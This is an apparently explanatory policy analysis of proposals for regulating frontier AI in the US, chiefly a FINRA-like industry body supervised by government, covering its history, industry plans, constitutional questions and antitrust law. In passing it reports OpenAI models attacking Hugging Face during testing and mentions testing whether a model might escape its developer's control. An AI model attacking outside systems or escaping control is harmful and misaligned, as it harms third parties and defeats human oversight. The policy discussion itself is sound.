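Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would preserve the most self-governance because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The developer with the biological-weapons filter could still choose its own risk levels and safeguards. Federal officials could block the model if it were dangerous enough, and California could still seek a fine if the company broke its promise.

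Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The developer could still design the filter, but the government would decide whether it was good enough. The developer's framework would become part of its case for approval, and rewriting it just before a release would help little unless officials agreed to the changes.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would leave companies the least control. It would place government evaluators inside them and let the government require limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. But it would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties. Liability could encourage companies to do more than the rules require, because they would have a financial reason to prevent harms the regulator hadn't thought of. Most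 of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

None of the three is likely to become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be introduced again. Even if that Congress passes one, Trump could veto it.

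## Could an industry body supervised by government work for AI?

The proposals in Congress would put a government regulator in charge of frontier AI. Several AI leaders have instead called for a self-regulatory organisation supervised by a government agency. Such a body could probably work if Congress required every frontier developer to join and let the agency overrule it. The body that three AI companies were planning in late 2026 would start without mandatory membership or an agency that could overrule it.

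### How FINRA works

Most of these proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people.

Thomas, who proposed an AI version in April 2026, explains how the arrangement works. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade, so a firm can't escape a strict rule by resigning. To rewrite a rule, FINRA publishes the new text, the public comments, and the SEC decides whether to approve it, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

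FINRA also inspects its members. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Industry fees cover FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

The SEC used to supervise less closely. In the 1930s Congress let stock exchanges and brokers largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to approve and change the private bodies' rules. The Cato Institute (2026), which recounts this history, expects government control over an AI body to grow in the same way. AI companies that ask for a body like FINRA may end up with more government control than they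 wanted.

### Price-fixing and the Madoff fraud

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks they almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between a stock's buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. The wider gap cost someone who bought and sold 1,000 shares an extra $125.

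Soon after newspapers reported the study, dealers in Microsoft, Intel and some other large stocks began using odd eighths, and the gap in those stocks fell by nearly half. A 1996 SEC report concluded that NASD had failed to enforce its rules and that dealers had too much influence over it. Dealers had also harassed colleagues who offered better prices. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, gave outsiders more seats on its boards and agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years. Brokerage firms paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

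Christie and Schultz could expose the practice because they had the price records. Outsiders would find it much harder to catch an AI body being lenient if it kept its test results secret.

Neither the industry body nor its supervisor detected Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in December 2008. His customers believed they had about $65 billion invested with him, but he had been paying earlier investors with later investors' money. NASD and then FINRA had regularly inspected his brokerage business, and a committee that FINRA appointed found in 2009 that its examiners had missed signs worth pursuing. But Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business, and FINRA had no authority over investment advisers.

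The SEC did have that authority. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. SEC staff had looked into him several times but never got outsiders to confirm that his trades had taken place.

Thomas argues that a fraudster like Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers but could not hide among a dozen AI developers. But Madoff was already well known as a former chairman of Nasdaq. The limits of FINRA's authority seem a better lesson for AI. A body limited to testing models about to go on sale would have missed the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

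FINRA's everyday record is also mixed. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and many who lost their jobs over it found work at another firm. FINRA does at least publish these records, which made the study possible.

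### When banks could leave

The SEC also tried supervising companies that were free to leave. In 2004 it offered to supervise the largest investment banks as whole groups, including parent companies it had no legal authority to regulate. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined. They had good reasons to join. The European Union was about to require group-wide supervision of foreign banks operating there, and the SEC let participating banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage businesses needed.

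By late September 2008, the SEC no longer supervised any of the five as an independent investment bank. Bear Stearns had collapsed and been forced into a sale, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and the other two had come under Federal Reserve supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September. He said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". In his view, the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the start.

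Cox had an interest in blaming the missing law instead of his own agency. That month the SEC's inspector general reported that staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns and done too little about them. Bear Stearns had also met the programme's capital requirements when it collapsed, so compulsory membership alone would not have saved it. Citigroup was under compulsory supervision and still needed a rescue in the same crisis.

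A compulsory AI body could also enforce a standard that measures the wrong thing. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, and a certificate can go out of date when a model changes. A developer could pass every required test and still release something dangerous.

### From a law student's proposal to an industry plan

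In April 2026 Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into an AI version of FINRA. For example, if a model scored above a danger threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without them, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, a government agency could sue.

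Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed something similar in June, pointing to existing bodies for electricity, medicine and finance. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described Google's version as verifying "independent, voluntary audits", which is much weaker than what Thomas wanted. OpenAI accepted in its own blueprint that month, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

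Hassabis made the best-known proposal on 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis hoped to have it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

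Days later, news broke that the Trump administration was considering its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the new regulator would answer to the SEC. It was unclear what the regulator would test for, who would pay for it or what the SEC's role would be.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. The SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing industry bodies, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

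The administration's plan stalled before it became an executive order. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's reporting, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against an industry standards body. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in. Instead, at the end of September, it received the voluntary accord that Zuckerberg had drafted.

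Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with plans for their own body without the government. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they hope to launch it by early 2027 and tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself. A 2027 launch would be too late to certify the auditors that companies have promised the White House they will hire by 31 December.

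| Proposal | Who takes part | Supervisor | Penalties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Every developer above a threshold | A new agency built around the testing centre | Fines and suspension of models | Needs an act of Congress |
| Hassabis | Volunteers, later every frontier developer selling in the US | Federal government | None at first, later exclusion from the US market | Not adopted by the government |
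| Administration | Undecided | SEC | Undecided | Stalled |
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with wider membership undecided | None at first | Undecided | Launch planned by early 2027 |

### Can a dozen rivals police one another?

FINRA has so many members that it can risk offending almost any one of them. An AI body might have only a dozen, each very wealthy and politically influential. Thomas accepts that having so few members concentrates power, but thinks it would also make the developers easier to watch. He expects them to want their rivals inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others, and those that can comply cheaply gain when the body enforces it.

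The Nasdaq scandal is a reason to doubt that an industry body supervised by government would work for AI. Dealers who competed for the same customers protected one another's profits for years and pressured those who refused to go along. A dozen AI developers could protect one another more easily, since each would know that it would be inspected too.

Thomas's main safeguard is a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. But so that the industry respects the independents, he would require each new one to win a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independents. With five industry governors, any three could block a candidate. This would probably exclude the industry's strongest critics, including some who know it best.

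The supervisor could compensate for a timid board. Under Thomas's plan, it could order the body to propose a rule by a certain date, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Companies would then have a reason to write a good rule, because otherwise officials would write it. The threat of regulation usually weakens once a law passes, but this design would preserve it.

An industry body supervised by government would work only if the supervisor were willing to act. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor would ultimately answer to the White House. He relies on the body's own board for independence, since the president couldn't remove its members. That would help if a president tried to misuse the body for political ends, but it would help less if a president told the supervisor to leave the industry alone.

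Industry funding also creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis. It suggests that only money from outside the industry should fund the writing of standards, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers.

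Suppose the body employed 200 engineers at $1 million each, the salary Thomas considers realistic. If four developers split the $200 million bill equally, each could threaten to withhold a quarter of it. A 0.1% levy on $200 billion of computing sales would raise the same amount without giving any developer that power.

Some critics worry about what the body would ignore. Tech Policy Press's *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define "what counts as an AI problem". The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that people would trust a body that tested for the dangers companies and security agencies fear but not for effects on jobs, privacy or inequality. Thomas deliberately limits his proposed body to catastrophic risks. That seems sensible for a technical organisation, provided legislators don't treat it as a reason to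 weaken laws covering other harms.

### Newcomers, foreign developers and open models

An industry body could keep out competitors by choosing who has to join and what they have to do. Gomez's "cartel" charge is most persuasive here, because the Standards Authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Under Thomas's plan, the government supervisor would control the threshold. The threshold would start at 10^26 calculations, which only a handful of models exceed, and later be based on what a model can do. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models built by start-ups and universities.

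Leaving developers out causes the opposite problem. According to Li's summary, the Standards Authority's first evaluations probably won't cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could then spend money and time on tests that their competitors skip, so they might keep the tests cheap and quick.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that Chinese developers have no obvious reason to listen to an American body. Thomas would make foreign companies follow the body's rules without giving them a vote. Cloud companies could not offer a foreign model to American customers until the body had certified it. The supervisor would keep a register of open models that had passed its tests. A company using one would have to declare, under penalty, that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards.

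Thomas admits that a determined person could still get an unregistered model, but he expects the rules to cover most business use, and therefore much of the risk. The rules would do more against accidents than against deliberate attacks, because a hospital would probably check the register before installing a model, but someone planning to make a biological weapon would not.

### Would it be constitutional?

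A private body that can keep a company's product off the market uses a power that normally belongs to government. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Courts haven't gone that far, but in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the litigation that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

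Cato argues that the body may be unconstitutional without close government supervision, but that supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It proposes several smaller bodies instead, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One for cyberattacks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies could write and run tests, but the government would have to make or promptly review any decision to block a model.

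This would match inspectors to their subjects better than putting the SEC in charge of everything. But some AI risks don't fit an existing agency. For instance, it is unclear which department would supervise tests of whether a model might escape its developer's control. Cato also accepts that developers might look for the most lenient body, so it wants a common federal minimum.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) suggests that a body like FINRA may suit AI, which moves faster than ordinary federal rule-making. It notes that the newspaper published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier, calling such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

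### Why rivals may need permission to slow down

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what AI companies can agree to without a statute authorizing it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If four developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would wait longer for a better product, and the developers would have less reason to cut prices in the meantime. A court could treat such an agreement much like one to raise prices.

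Safety is a weak defence against antitrust claims. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had stopped engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable, because Congress had already decided in favour of it. AI developers that blame competition for unsafe products make an argument similar to the society's.

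Sharing safety information carries less legal risk, since warning a rival about a flaw in its model doesn't raise anyone's prices. Writing standards together is also usually legal, but companies can abuse it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited people to pack a standards meeting and vote down a plastic alternative. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

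Several AI leaders publicly supported a slowdown in September 2026, but customers who sued over a slowdown would need more evidence than similar statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that competitors behaving alike is not enough to suggest an agreement. Companies are also generally free to campaign together for a law. Customers might also point to private talks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a joint body before Dario Amodei called for coordination in September. But talks about how to test models are not the same as an agreement to delay them.

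Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about work a company can do alone, such as OpenAI's September pause. A waiver matters more if each company will stop only when the others do.

Even without a waiver, the Justice Department can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favorable answer would reassure them about the government, but customers could still sue.

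Thomas suggests the president could act sooner by using the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements with protection from antitrust law. Developers could then write testing guidelines together and submit them to the government for approval. But membership would still be voluntary, so Thomas considers a statute essential.

A statute that gives a government agency power over an industry body can help protect that body from antitrust law, as two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the Court held that antitrust law applied. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions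 because the SEC had authority over them and was actively supervising them. On this reasoning, the Standards Authority could expect little protection from antitrust law while nobody in government supervises it.

The *Gordon* case also shows that an exemption can hurt customers, since investors had been paying fixed commissions for generations. An AI statute could limit that danger by letting developers agree only on safety tests and on pauses that the supervisor had approved in public. Developers would still have to compete on price and, except during an approved pause, on how soon they release models.
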